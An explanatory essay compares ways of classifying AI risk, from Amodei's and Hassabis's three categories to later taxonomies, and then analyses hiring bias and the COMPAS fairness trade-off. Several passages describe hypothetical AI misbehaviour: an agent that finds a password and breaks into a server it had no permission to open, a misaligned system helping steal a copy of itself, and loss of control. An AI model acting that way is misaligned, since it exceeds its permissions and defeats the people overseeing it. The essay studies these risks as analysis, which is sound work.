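# Three categories of AI risk: near-term harms, misuse and risks from artificial general intelligence, and why they call for different responses

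## The three categories and where they come from

People who build, study or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often sort its dangers into three categories: near-term harms, misuse, and risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI). An example of a near-term harm is a student citing a scientific paper that a chatbot made up. It would be misuse if a person with no training in biology used a chatbot to work out how to make a deadly virus. An AGI risk would have come true if an AI system became so capable that its makers could no longer switch it off. Chatbots make up papers every day, but the other two examples are, so far, things that people fear and try to prevent.

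Near-term harms are those that AI systems already cause in ordinary use without anyone intending them. The main ones are bias, such as a hiring system that marks women down, and false information. Misuse is harm that people cause by using AI maliciously or negligently, so it includes harm caused by a terrorist and by a hospital manager who lets an untested system decide which patients to see first. AGI risks are the dangers that people cannot control very capable AI systems, or that such systems pursue values their makers did not intend.

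The heads of two leading AI laboratories set out this division in 2023. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, did so in testimony to the US Senate in July, and Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, did so in an interview with the *Guardian* in October. Both were warning about a product their own companies sell, so they know it unusually well but also have an interest in which dangers lawmakers focus on.

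### The basic terms

Each category concerns what a trained model does, which programmers do not write out by hand. They set up a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values (its parameters) and run a procedure that repeatedly nudges those values until the function does well on examples, such as predicting the next word in a text. The result is a very long list of numbers, and nobody can tell from it how the model will behave in every situation. Amodei conceded in his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) that it was hard to know all the bad behaviours a system was capable of without first releasing it widely. A company may therefore discover a bias, a dangerous skill or an unwanted goal only once the public has the model.

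A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, so the label shifts to newer models as the technology improves. Regulating frontier models requires a more precise definition, and Hassabis and Amodei propose different ones. In his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis proposes that a new standards body set pass marks on a regularly updated group of tests. Any model that reached them would count as "Frontier-class". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei would instead use the amount of computing power behind the model. A small, cleverly trained model could therefore meet Hassabis's definition but not Amodei's.

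A plain chatbot only answers questions, while an agent takes a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages, to finish an assigned task. In 2023 Amodei told the Senate that most AI systems were passive and merely conversed with users. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) describes systems that would work on tasks for hours, days or weeks as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when necessary.

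AGI is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across the whole range of cognitive tasks, though some definitions are stricter than others. In an interview with TIME's Billy Perrigo, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025), Hassabis proposed a strict test, which is whether the system could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had. Perrigo pointed out that others in the industry mean something more commercial, a system that does economically valuable work better or more cheaply than a person. Amodei writes of "powerful AI", meaning a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to do anything a person can do through a computer, and running as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. A system could take over most office work and still fail the Einstein test. It could also be hard to control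 long before it passed that test, so the danger could arise before people agree on what counts as AGI.

Hassabis now expects AGI sooner than he did in 2023. In July of that year, he said he would not be surprised to see something like AGI within a decade. He told Perrigo in 2025 that it was maybe five to ten years away, and in his 2026 essay he wrote that it was "probably only a few short years away". Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further.

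Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend, and a system that fails at this is misaligned. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, testified beside Amodei that systems should act as intended "in agreement with our values and norms" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). By this stricter standard, a model that helps a poisoner fails even though it does what its user intends.

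Controllability is people's ability to correct, restrict or shut down an AI system, and it is separate from alignment. If a misaligned system is still controllable, its makers can turn it off and try again, but if nobody can turn it off, avoiding harm depends on having aligned it correctly beforehand. Roughly speaking, the worst outcomes in the AGI category require both alignment and controllability to fail.

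### Amodei's three buckets

The hearing took place on 25 July 2023, before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Amodei sorted the risks by time because the technology was advancing so quickly. He measured the power of an AI system, roughly, by multiplying the number of chips used in training, the speed of those chips and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were getting about twice as efficient every year. Multiplied together, those rates give growth of about 6 to 20 times a year (2 × 1.4 × 2 at the low end, 5 × 2 × 2 at the high end). Because Congress takes years to pass a law, Amodei urged the senators to write policy for the technology of two or three years ahead, which might look nothing like the chatbots they had tried.

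Amodei's short-term risks were those already present or about to be: privacy, copyright, bias, factual accuracy, and the potential to generate misinformation or propaganda. (Propaganda is usually deliberate, so this category includes some misuse as well as near-term harms.) Medium-term risks were two to three years away. By then, he expected, AI systems might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse them for large-scale destruction, above all in biology. Long-term risks would come as systems gained autonomy and the ability to act directly on the outside world. People might then struggle to control them, and a sufficiently powerful system might threaten humanity as a whole, which the field calls existential risk. He gave no date for these risks. He also admitted that some concerns did not fit the categories, such as AI's effect on employment, which would probably take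 a different form in each period.

He asked the senators to focus most on the medium term. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he told them that these risks combine "imminence and severity". Bias was imminent but would not kill thousands of people at once. Loss of control might be worse than any weapon, but it was abstract and distant, and he thought legislators could best approach it by practising on nearer dangers.

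The evidence for the ranking came from a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon need knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, and the team asked whether AI systems could supply it. Amodei reported that they could supply some of it, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from the trend, he saw a substantial risk that AI systems would fill in all the missing pieces in two to three years unless somebody put safeguards in place. The senators had to take much of this on trust, because Amodei described the findings only in coarse outline. That was sensible given the subject, and he offered more detail in private briefings. The study itself could not confirm his extrapolation from some of the pieces to all of them.

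Amodei put misuse first, but the safety tests he wanted new models to pass before release could cover all three categories. Threats to national security would have top priority. He added that the tests could also cover bias, misinformation, privacy, child safety and copyright, and could measure whether an autonomous system could escape control.

### Hassabis's three categories

Hassabis had already described most of this classification by July 2023, when he gave an interview to the podcast *Decoder* (transcribed by Podchaser). He described asking chatbots for the key papers in a field of research and getting plausible but invented ones, which combined the titles of two real papers or listed the most famous names in the field as authors. He called watermarks on AI-generated media "a very very pressing need right now" because of deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings of people) and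 disinformation. He worried that bad actors who could not build a powerful system themselves could adapt one that somebody else had released. He said that nobody was near AGI, and that the next five or ten years were the time to do the research, so that nobody would be starting on it "on the eve" of AGI's arrival.

In October, shortly before an international summit on AI safety in Britain, he divided these concerns into three categories for the *Guardian*: near-term harms such as misinformation and bias, possible misuse of the technology by rogue actors, and the longer-term risk from AGI itself. He said that all three were equally important and that people had to work on them at the same time.

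So Amodei ranked the categories and Hassabis declined to. I would not make too much of the disagreement, though, because

 the two men were answering different questions. A legislature can take up only so many bills, and Amodei had a few minutes to tell one where to start. Hassabis was talking about what the field as a whole should work on, and a field can do several things at the same time. Nor was the division peculiar to them. Bengio told the same Senate hearing that the risks ran from immediate ones like discrimination, through growing ones like disinformation, to a future loss of control over superhuman AI. Other researchers group the risks on quite different principles.

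### The dispute around Bletchley Park

The summit that followed Hassabis's interview took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. At a Chatham House event a week earlier, the chair, Olivia O'Sullivan, described concerns about new bioweapons, highly effective disinformation and, as some argued, danger from AI systems themselves. The British government had chosen to focus on two risks from frontier models, misuse and loss of control. It held that other international bodies were already dealing with bias and discrimination, and it did not deny that these were real problems.

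Many people found that answer inadequate. More than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and experts signed an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling the summit a missed opportunity. They complained that ministers were discussing remote catastrophes while algorithms were already causing people to lose jobs and be refused loans. They also complained that the summit included large technology companies but hardly any of the workers and communities that AI affected most.

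American lawmakers had raised similar concerns in July. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee record, Senator Josh Hawley listed workers, children, consumers and national security as his priorities, and Senator Amy Klobuchar wanted to talk about fake election advertisements. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, took the extinction warnings seriously but also described job losses as potentially one of the worst nightmares. Politicians can act more easily on harms with identifiable victims. The government's defence was also partly reasonable, because a two-day meeting on every AI problem might well have settled none of them, but it holds only if the other bodies deal with the problems the meeting left out.

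### What the two men list in 2026

Amodei's January 2026 essay starts from a thought experiment. Suppose that around 2027 a country appeared with 50 million inhabitants, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think much faster than everyone else. What should a national security adviser worry about? Amodei has five answers:

- The country might have hostile goals of its own (he calls these autonomy risks).
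- Terrorists or other destructive people might put its inhabitants to work.
- A dictator or a rogue company might use it to seize power.
- It might wreck the economy just by competing peacefully, through mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of wealth.
- The sheer speed of change might destabilise the world in ways that are hard to foresee.

This later categorization splits misuse in two, according to whether the perpetrator wants to cause destruction or to rule. It adds a category for employment, which had none of its own in 2023, and omits bias, privacy, copyright and factual accuracy.

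Hassabis had already shortened his list by 2025, when he told Perrigo that there were "two main buckets of risk", bad actors and AGI itself. Perrigo had asked him for the worst case, which may explain why he didn't mention everyday errors. His July 2026 essay is better evidence of the shorter list, because he chose the subject himself. Hassabis writes that frontier models already pose challenges for cybersecurity and that nuclear and biological threats may soon emerge. Later, he expects the problem of controlling agents that improve themselves, along with "unknown issues" that will become clearer with time. He does not mention bias, and the 2023 concern about deepfakes appears only in a suggestion that companies should watermark AI-generated images.

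By then the two to three years of Amodei's 2023 forecast had passed. By his account, misuse had moved from a medium-term risk to a present one in cybersecurity, but not yet in biology, which had been his main concern in 2023. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as proof that AI now poses very real risks to cybersecurity. He says biological risks "may soon follow", with serious autonomy risks perhaps not far behind.

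The missing entry alone does not show that the two men think bias no longer matters. Amodei's January essay is explicitly about a level of AI beyond today's, and Hassabis was proposing a way to test frontier models, so each had a reason to leave ordinary harms out. Amodei's two proposals for mandatory testing make a closer comparison because they have the same purpose. The tests he proposed in 2023 could have covered bias, misinformation and privacy, while those he proposed in 2026 cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up those dangers. He would let the government block a model on those four grounds only. A model that discriminated against job applicants could still go on sale, and any remedy would have to come from another law.

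## How the sorting works and where it breaks

"Near-term" describes when the harm comes, "misuse" describes whether somebody intends it, and "AGI" describes how capable the system is. Because these criteria differ, a risk can fit all three categories or none. Deliberate harm done with an AGI in the near future would fit all three, while accidental harm caused by a less capable system in the distant future would fit none.

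In a simplified version, each question has only two answers: the harm is already here or still to come, somebody intends it or nobody does, and the system is either AGI or something less. That makes eight combinations, but two would need AGI to be doing harm today, which leaves six. Three of these fit exactly one category. Two fit two categories each. A fake recording that somebody makes today to swing an election is both near-term and misuse, and a future dictator's use of AGI would be both misuse and an AGI risk. The last combination fits no category. It is unintended harm, some years from now, from a system short of AGI, such as a bias that first appears in a lending system in 2030.

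Definitions can fix some of this. If near-term harms include only unintended ones, the fake recording is clearly misuse. But "near-term" then depends on intent as well as timing, and the name refers only to timing. Counting negligence as misuse complicates the sorting further, because a negligent person intends no harm and has to be judged by what they should have done.

At the 2023 hearing, Amodei switched mid-sentence from sorting risks by when they occur to sorting them by what causes them. According to the *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*, he described short-term risks as ones "that we face right now" and medium-term risks as ones "related to misuse", and he described long-term risks by what the models themselves might do.

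### Sorting six cases

A hiring tool that marks women down is the easiest case to sort. Nobody intended the bias, the software is nowhere near AGI, and the harm is already happening, so its timing makes it a near-term harm. But if the personnel manager learns about the bias and keeps using the tool, the harm becomes negligent misuse, even though the software and the victims are the same.

An election deepfake counts as a near-term harm when risks are sorted by time, but as misuse when they are sorted by intent. Amodei sorts by time, so propaganda falls in his short-term category. Intent is the better guide here, because making a model more accurate would not stop a person who wants a fake and might well make the fake more convincing.

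When a lawyer files a brief full of court cases that a chatbot invented, the invention is a near-term harm, like the made-up scientific paper that a student cites. But a lawyer has a professional duty to check citations before giving them to a judge, so the filing is also negligent misuse. The classification depends on how much checking the user owed to other people, which none of the three questions covers.

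Negligence causes the same difficulty for existential risks ("x-risks"), which AI safety researchers often divide into accidents and misuse. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected that the word "accident" makes a painfully obvious risk sound unpredictable. A company that ignored every warning and released a dangerous system would not have wanted a catastrophe, but it could hardly blame one on bad luck. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. That seems right about how people use the word, but it doesn't settle whether a careless company should be grouped with the attackers or with honest engineers whose product failed.

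An AI-assisted cyberattack is misuse because the attacker intends the damage, no matter when the attack happens. When a medium-term risk arrives, as this one has, it can stay in the same category if risks are sorted by intent rather than by time.

The fifth case is an agent that breaks into a network unasked. For example, a company might ask it to collect sales figures from a server it has no permission to open, and it finds a password and goes in anyway. Nobody intended the break-in, so it isn't misuse, and its category depends on the system's capability. Today's systems fall short of AGI, so a strict reading makes the break-in a near-term harm, in the same category as the hiring tool. That is odd, because getting round a restriction to complete a task is the behaviour people fear most from AGI. The sorting gives a sensible answer only if capability is a matter of degree and the break-in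 can count as an early, mild case of an AGI risk.

Mass job loss does not fit neatly into any of the three categories, and Amodei conceded the same of his own. Employers who replace some of their staff with software intend those redundancies but not mass unemployment, so the result is not clearly misuse. Nor is it clearly an AGI risk, because the software need not be AGI, at least by Hassabis's Einstein test. The losses could be called near-term harms once they happen, but the usual remedies for such harms would not help, because the software has no fault to correct.

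### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

The words "near-term" and "long-term" were causing confusion well before 2023. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, examined how researchers on AI ethics and safety used them, and found that the pair stood for four different choices about what to work on:

- Capabilities: the effects of current AI systems, or of much more advanced ones.
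- Impacts: AI's immediate effects on society, or possible effects much further into the future.
- Certainty: problems that are fairly certain and well understood, or more speculative ones.
- Extremity: effects of every size, or chiefly those that may be very large.

Each of these is a spectrum. Capabilities and impacts are both about time, though in different senses, while certainty and extremity have more to do with people's reasons for choosing a problem. The four are not fully independent, since anyone who wants to work on the very largest effects may have to accept some speculation. Prunkl and Whittlestone also found one author defining near-term issues by their date and long-term issues by the power of the technology, a switch that Amodei later made too.

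The most useful result is the distinction between capabilities and impacts, since a simple system can have effects that last for generations. A hiring tool is "near-term" in that it exists now, but a woman who misses her first job because of it may earn less for the rest of her career. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that spread through current algorithms could make inequality permanently worse, and how software that relies on large amounts of data is changing what people expect of privacy. They placed most of their work in this area because other researchers had neglected it.

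Treating the four as one also makes people misunderstand what they disagree about. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was coming soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important it was to work on the risks of superhuman AI and whether anyone could usefully do so yet.

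The four dimensions do not include intent. Prunkl and Whittlestone were analyzing a division into two categories, and misuse was not one of them. Their analysis therefore explains why near-term harms and AGI risks make an awkward pair, but it does not settle where misuse belongs.

### Schemes that stick to one question

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Hassabis's company, Google DeepMind, groups risks together if similar measures would reduce them, which depends largely on who, if anyone, has bad intentions. It identifies four areas. In misuse, a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system does not realise that its output will cause harm. Structural risks come from interactions between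 many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

The sorting no longer depends on time or capability at all. Despite the paper's title, the four areas apply to AI in general, so nobody has to decide whether the agent that broke into the server was close to AGI. The break-in was misalignment if the agent knew that its developer would object, and a mistake if it believed it was allowed to open the server.

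This is harder to apply in practice than in theory, because somebody has to find out what a model knows. Shah and colleagues use "know" broadly enough to include cases where a model has only learned an "instinctive" bias. On that reading even the hiring tool might be misaligned, which is not what most people mean by the word. They also say that the four areas are "not a categorization", since the areas overlap and leave things out. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal a copy of itself, and they would respond with measures against both misuse and misalignment.

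The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that governments commissioned after the Bletchley Park summit, sorts risks roughly by how the harm comes about. Its three headings are malicious use, where somebody intends the harm; malfunctions, where the system fails; and systemic risks, where the system works but its widespread use does the damage. Prunkl was one of the report's two lead writers, and the headings don't include "near-term" or "long-term".

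The malfunctions category includes both invented facts and loss of control, which the three categories of 2023 put at opposite ends. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the two by whether people can recover. Loss of control means that a system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it, so an agent that a technician can still switch off has malfunctioned but does not count as loss of control.

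The 2026 International AI Safety Report covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It therefore leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered. Leaving out bias was a decision about scope, since a biased hiring tool would fit quite well under the report's category of malfunctions.

The word "systemic" can also cause confusion, because European Union law uses it for large-scale harm from general-purpose models. The EU's list of such risks includes chemical and biological weapons (Chin, 2025, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*). An engineered epidemic is therefore a systemic risk under EU law, while the international report classifies it as malicious use.

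### Keeping the questions apart

Another solution is to ask several questions and record each answer separately. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists and classifications, and 1,480 of the entries contained enough detail for coding by cause. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the database's public page, gives matching totals. The coders asked three things about each risk:

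- Entity: 42% of the risks came from an AI system's decision or action and 38% from a person's. The other 21% involved both or were unclear.
- Intent: 35% were intentional and 35% unintentional, which leaves about 30% where the source did not make it clear.
- Timing: 62% arose after the system's release and 13% before it. The remaining 25% covered both periods or gave no time.

Each risk gets exactly one answer to each question, so classifying the deepfake no longer requires choosing between its date and its maker's intent. The drawback is a large "other" group under every heading. Timing here refers to whether a risk arises before or after release, which is not what Amodei meant by it. A chatbot's error today and an AI takeover in 2040 would both come after release, so they get the same timing code.

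The percentages measure how often people who write lists of AI risks mention each kind of cause, not how likely or serious the risks are. Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether outsiders would code the same risks the same way.

A second part of the repository sorts risks by the kind of harm, into seven domains with 24 subdivisions. It separates false information that a system produces by accident from disinformation that somebody spreads on purpose. In Hassabis's 2023 list, "misinformation" could have meant either.

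The definitions give the following results for the six cases. The researchers placed only some of these cases, so placing the rest is a matter of judgement.

| Case | The three categories (what decides) | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | Slattery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Near-term harm (time) | Mistake, or misalignment on a broad reading | Outside the 2026 scope | AI, unintentional |
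| Election deepfake | Misuse (intent) | Misuse | Malicious use | Human, intentional |
| Lawyer's invented citations | Near-term harm and negligent misuse (duty to check) | Mistake | Malfunction | Other, unintentional |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Misuse (intent) | Misuse | Malicious use | Human, intentional |
| Agent's unasked break-in | Early case of an AGI risk (capability) | Misalignment or mistake | Malfunction | AI, intentional |
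| Mass job loss | None | Structural risk | Systemic risk | Human, unintentional |

All the schemes agree about the deepfake and the cyberattack, where a person clearly wants the harm. Nearly all the disagreement is about harm that no person wants. The break-in counts as intentional in the last column because Slattery and colleagues use the word for any expected result of pursuing a goal, including an AI system's goal. Sorting by timing would not have separated the six cases, since they all happen after release.

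### Structural risk and concentration of power

Job loss belongs to a larger group of harms that the three categories miss. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that analysts who looked only for misuse and accidents considered only the most immediate cause of a harm, either the person who misused the technology or the machine that failed. Their main example was Europe's railways before the First World War. Mobilisation depended on interlocking timetables, so a government had to call up its whole army quickly or not at all, and on one interpretation this helped to turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but the example shows how a technology could contribute to harm even when it works as designed and nobody misuses it.

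As a test, Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest imagining one person behaving better. A would-be poisoner's change of heart removes the danger from that poisoner, but if one general in 1914 had been more cautious, the military timetables would still have pushed all the others towards war. They compare the second case to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

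AI could raise the risk of nuclear war even if it took no part in the fighting. Deterrence works only if each side believes that it could still strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a government might fear losing its weapons and feel pressure to use them early in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that nobody yet knew how plausible this was.

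The pressure can also run the other way, from the surroundings to the AI system. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and commentators at first blamed its vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They were under pressure to impress a new chief executive and feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors'.

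The Uber case fits the test less well than the railways do, because one engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on might have saved a life. The crash is perhaps best described as having a structural cause as well as individual ones. Shah's worry in the exchange with Krueger, that "structural" suggests nobody in particular was in the wrong, applies here. Krueger had the opposite worry, that if people call such events accidents, they will conclude that developers just need to be more careful and overlook the incentives that reward carelessness.

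The three categories leave out some risks that most longer lists include. Slattery and colleagues found that more than three-quarters of the documents they reviewed discussed social, economic or environmental harm, a domain that includes job loss and races between developers. Only 7% discussed risks from AI systems interacting with one another.

Concentration of power is harder to place because it can come about in different ways. A general who uses AI surveillance to take over a country is misusing AI, but a company that captures a market because AI favours large firms may simply have sold a good product. Researchers classify the problem according to which of these they have in mind. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) puts power that rulers entrench through censorship and surveillance under malicious use. It puts mass unemployment under a separate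 heading, the AI race, because competition pushes firms to automate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats both concentration of power and mass unemployment as systemic risks, for which responsibility is spread over many people and organisations.

The DeepMind definitions leave out harm that the developer intends. Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as harm that goes against the developer's intent. If a developer wants to seize power and its system obeys, the harm is neither of these, and it is certainly not a mistake. It isn't structural either, because a change in that one company's behaviour would prevent it. Shah and colleagues warn that their list is incomplete, but this is an awkward omission for a paper by an AI developer. The looser 2023 category covers the case, since "misuse" in its ordinary sense includes misuse by the maker, although Hassabis's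 phrase "rogue actors" directs attention to outsiders.

A would-be dictator might also fail to control the system. Replying to Krueger, Rob Bensinger argued that this would be an accident, because the dictator's wishes make no difference once the system stops obeying. That classification is sensible, but anyone trying to prevent the outcome would still want to know about the dictator.

### What speaks for keeping the categories

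Asking more questions about each risk could fix most of these faults, but the result soon becomes unwieldy. Chin describes risks along seven dimensions, including whether a harm comes from a model's skill or its failure, whether it reaches people outside the activity that caused it, and whether it is direct or indirect. One dimension has three possible values and the other six have two, which gives 192 combinations. The extra detail doesn't guarantee a good answer either. Chin codes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as "internalized", meaning that the harm falls mainly on those directly involved, which is hard to believe of an epidemic.

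Three rough categories are easy to remember, and most people can sort the typical cases without definitions. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe "near-term" and "long-term" as clusters of issues that tend to go together, and the same description suits all three categories. A cluster can be useful even if some cases don't clearly fit it, as long as nobody settles those cases by label alone. Grey and Segerie expect most real risks to combine several causes, but they keep their own three categories because these help to explain the subject.

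Separating misuse from AGI risks also prevents a common misunderstanding. One person who replied to Krueger observed that newcomers naturally assume the main danger is people using AI for evil ends, and so miss the possibility that people fail to control it at all. Krueger would prefer that everyone spell out exactly what they mean, which works in a long paper but less well in a few minutes before a Senate committee.

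The 2023 categories also include ordinary harms, which the more rigorous schemes tend to leave out. Shah and colleagues cover only harm severe enough to damage humanity significantly, and Bengio and colleagues leave bias to other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel. Both explain their choice, but an official relying on either document would have to look elsewhere for advice about the hiring tool.

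## How bias and false information arise in ordinary use, and what reduces them

Suppose a company trained a hiring tool on ten years of applications for engineering jobs, then found that it marks women down. The company could look for the cause in at least five places.

One source of bias is the records the tool learns from. Most past applicants were men, so the tool has few examples of women who did well or badly, and its predictions about women are less reliable. Adding more records of women would help.

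More data would not fix a bad label, which is the outcome the tool learns to predict. The company wants to know who will do the job well, but its records show only whom its managers hired and promoted. If those managers passed over capable women, the tool will learn to do the same, and more data of this kind will only make it imitate them more closely. Deleting the gender column doesn't solve the problem either, because a women's college or a career break carries much of the same information.

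The training objective can also introduce bias. Training usually rewards accuracy averaged over everyone, so mistakes about a small group barely lower the score. If 90% of applicants are men, a rule that is correct for 90% of the men and 60% of the women scores 87% overall. A rule that is correct for 85% of both men and women scores 85%, so training would choose the first rule.

Somebody then has to choose a threshold to turn scores into decisions, and a high threshold magnifies small differences between groups. Suppose women's scores average a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) below men's, and both follow a bell curve. A threshold that 5% of the men pass will let through about 3.3% of the women, a third fewer, even though the two groups' scores overlap almost completely.

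Finally, the harm depends on how widely employers use the tool. A prejudiced manager affects one department, and an applicant can try elsewhere, but software repeats its bias wherever employers install it. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use screening software from a single firm, Workday. The woman who is turned down sees only a rejection, perhaps the same one from several employers, and cannot tell which step in the chain caused it.

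### Why nobody can equalise every kind of error

Even with better records and a better label, someone would still have to choose which kinds of error to equalize across groups. The best-known example is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups.

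Both were right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool that satisfies Northpointe's standard must make unequal errors. The proof is one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group who go on to reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of high-risk ratings that turn out to be correct.
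- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rated low-risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rated high-risk.

The equation holds however the tool works, because it follows from counting people. For example, a tool might have a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, where half of one group will reoffend but only a fifth of the other.

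| Out of 1,000 people | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk (70% of them) | 350 | 140 |
| All high-risk ratings (70% are correct) | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong high-risk ratings | 150 | 60 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 60/800 = 7.5% |

The tool's high-risk ratings are equally reliable in both groups, and it misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who would not have reoffended are four times as likely to be rated high-risk if they belong to the group where reoffending is more common.

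Equalising the false positive rates requires giving up something else. If both groups have false positive and false negative rates of 30%, only 37% of the high-risk ratings in the group with the lower base rate will be correct, compared with 70% in the other. If the PPV stays at 0.7 and both false positive rates are 7.5%, the tool must miss 82.5% of the reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool makes no false positives. Greater accuracy narrows the gap between the false positive rates. With a PPV of 0.9, they would be about 7.8% and 1.9%. The ratio would still be four to one, but far fewer people would be wrongly rated.

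Chouldechova's data covered 6,150 defendants scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Among them, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. According to the equation, these base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants if PPV and FNR were the same for both groups. The rest of the gap that ProPublica found must come from differences in PPV and FNR. COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than white ones, which further raises the false positive rate for Black defendants.

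All this assumes that the base rates are accurate, but they have the same problem as the hiring label. Court records include only the offences that the authorities learned of. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, its residents will appear to reoffend more often, and the equation cannot correct for that.

Which error matters most depends largely on what a high rating leads to. When it leads to a longer sentence, a false positive harms the defendant. When it leads to a place on a support programme, as with a tool that the US federal probation service uses, a false negative may be worse for the person whom the tool overlooks. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. She calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and data about defendants cannot settle the ratio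 because it depends on how much weight people give to crime prevented and liberty lost.

A software company is badly placed to make such a choice and has little right to make it alone. Legislators and courts, who have to defend the choice in public, should make it for sentencing and bail, and employers should make it for hiring, within the limits of discrimination law. The company can publish its tool's error rates for each group, which the others need to choose sensibly.

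### What audits of hiring models have found

An employer no longer needs ten years of records to automate screening, because it can give an application to a language model and ask for a verdict. Any bias then comes from the text the model learned from and from the tuning its developer did afterwards. The employer can't inspect either of these, but it can still test the model's verdicts for bias.

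Gao and colleagues borrowed their test from labour economists, who for decades have sent employers pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the name. They wrote four pairs of profiles for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, 24,024 pairs in all. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They then had fourteen models act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

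The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured the white names by 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points found among human recruiters in a field experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Of the thirteen later models, four showed no clear gap and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, although two of those nine results were weak enough to be chance given how many models the study tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, one by 5.8 points.

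Gao and colleagues conclude that developers' tuning probably removed the old bias and overcorrected in many cases. That is plausible, but their comparison includes only one "before" model. They also point out that favoring Black applicants is discrimination.

Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the three-point gap, gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of them. Most of these differences cancelled out in the average, because the model favored the Black name in some pairs and the white name in others. A model could therefore show no average gap and still reject people because of their names. Some of this may be sensitivity to any change of name, whatever race it suggests, which would still be unfair to the applicant.

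Another audit, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), had less encouraging results. It tested six models whose parameters anyone can download, varying the wording of the job advertisement. When the advertisement used "agentic" language, which asks for assertive and independent people, the models gave women lower scores. "Communal" language, about cooperation and support, partly reversed the penalty. Wording that hinted at excluding outsiders lowered the scores of non-white candidates by much more, with effects of 0.65 to 0.76 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means the groups' scores do not overlap.

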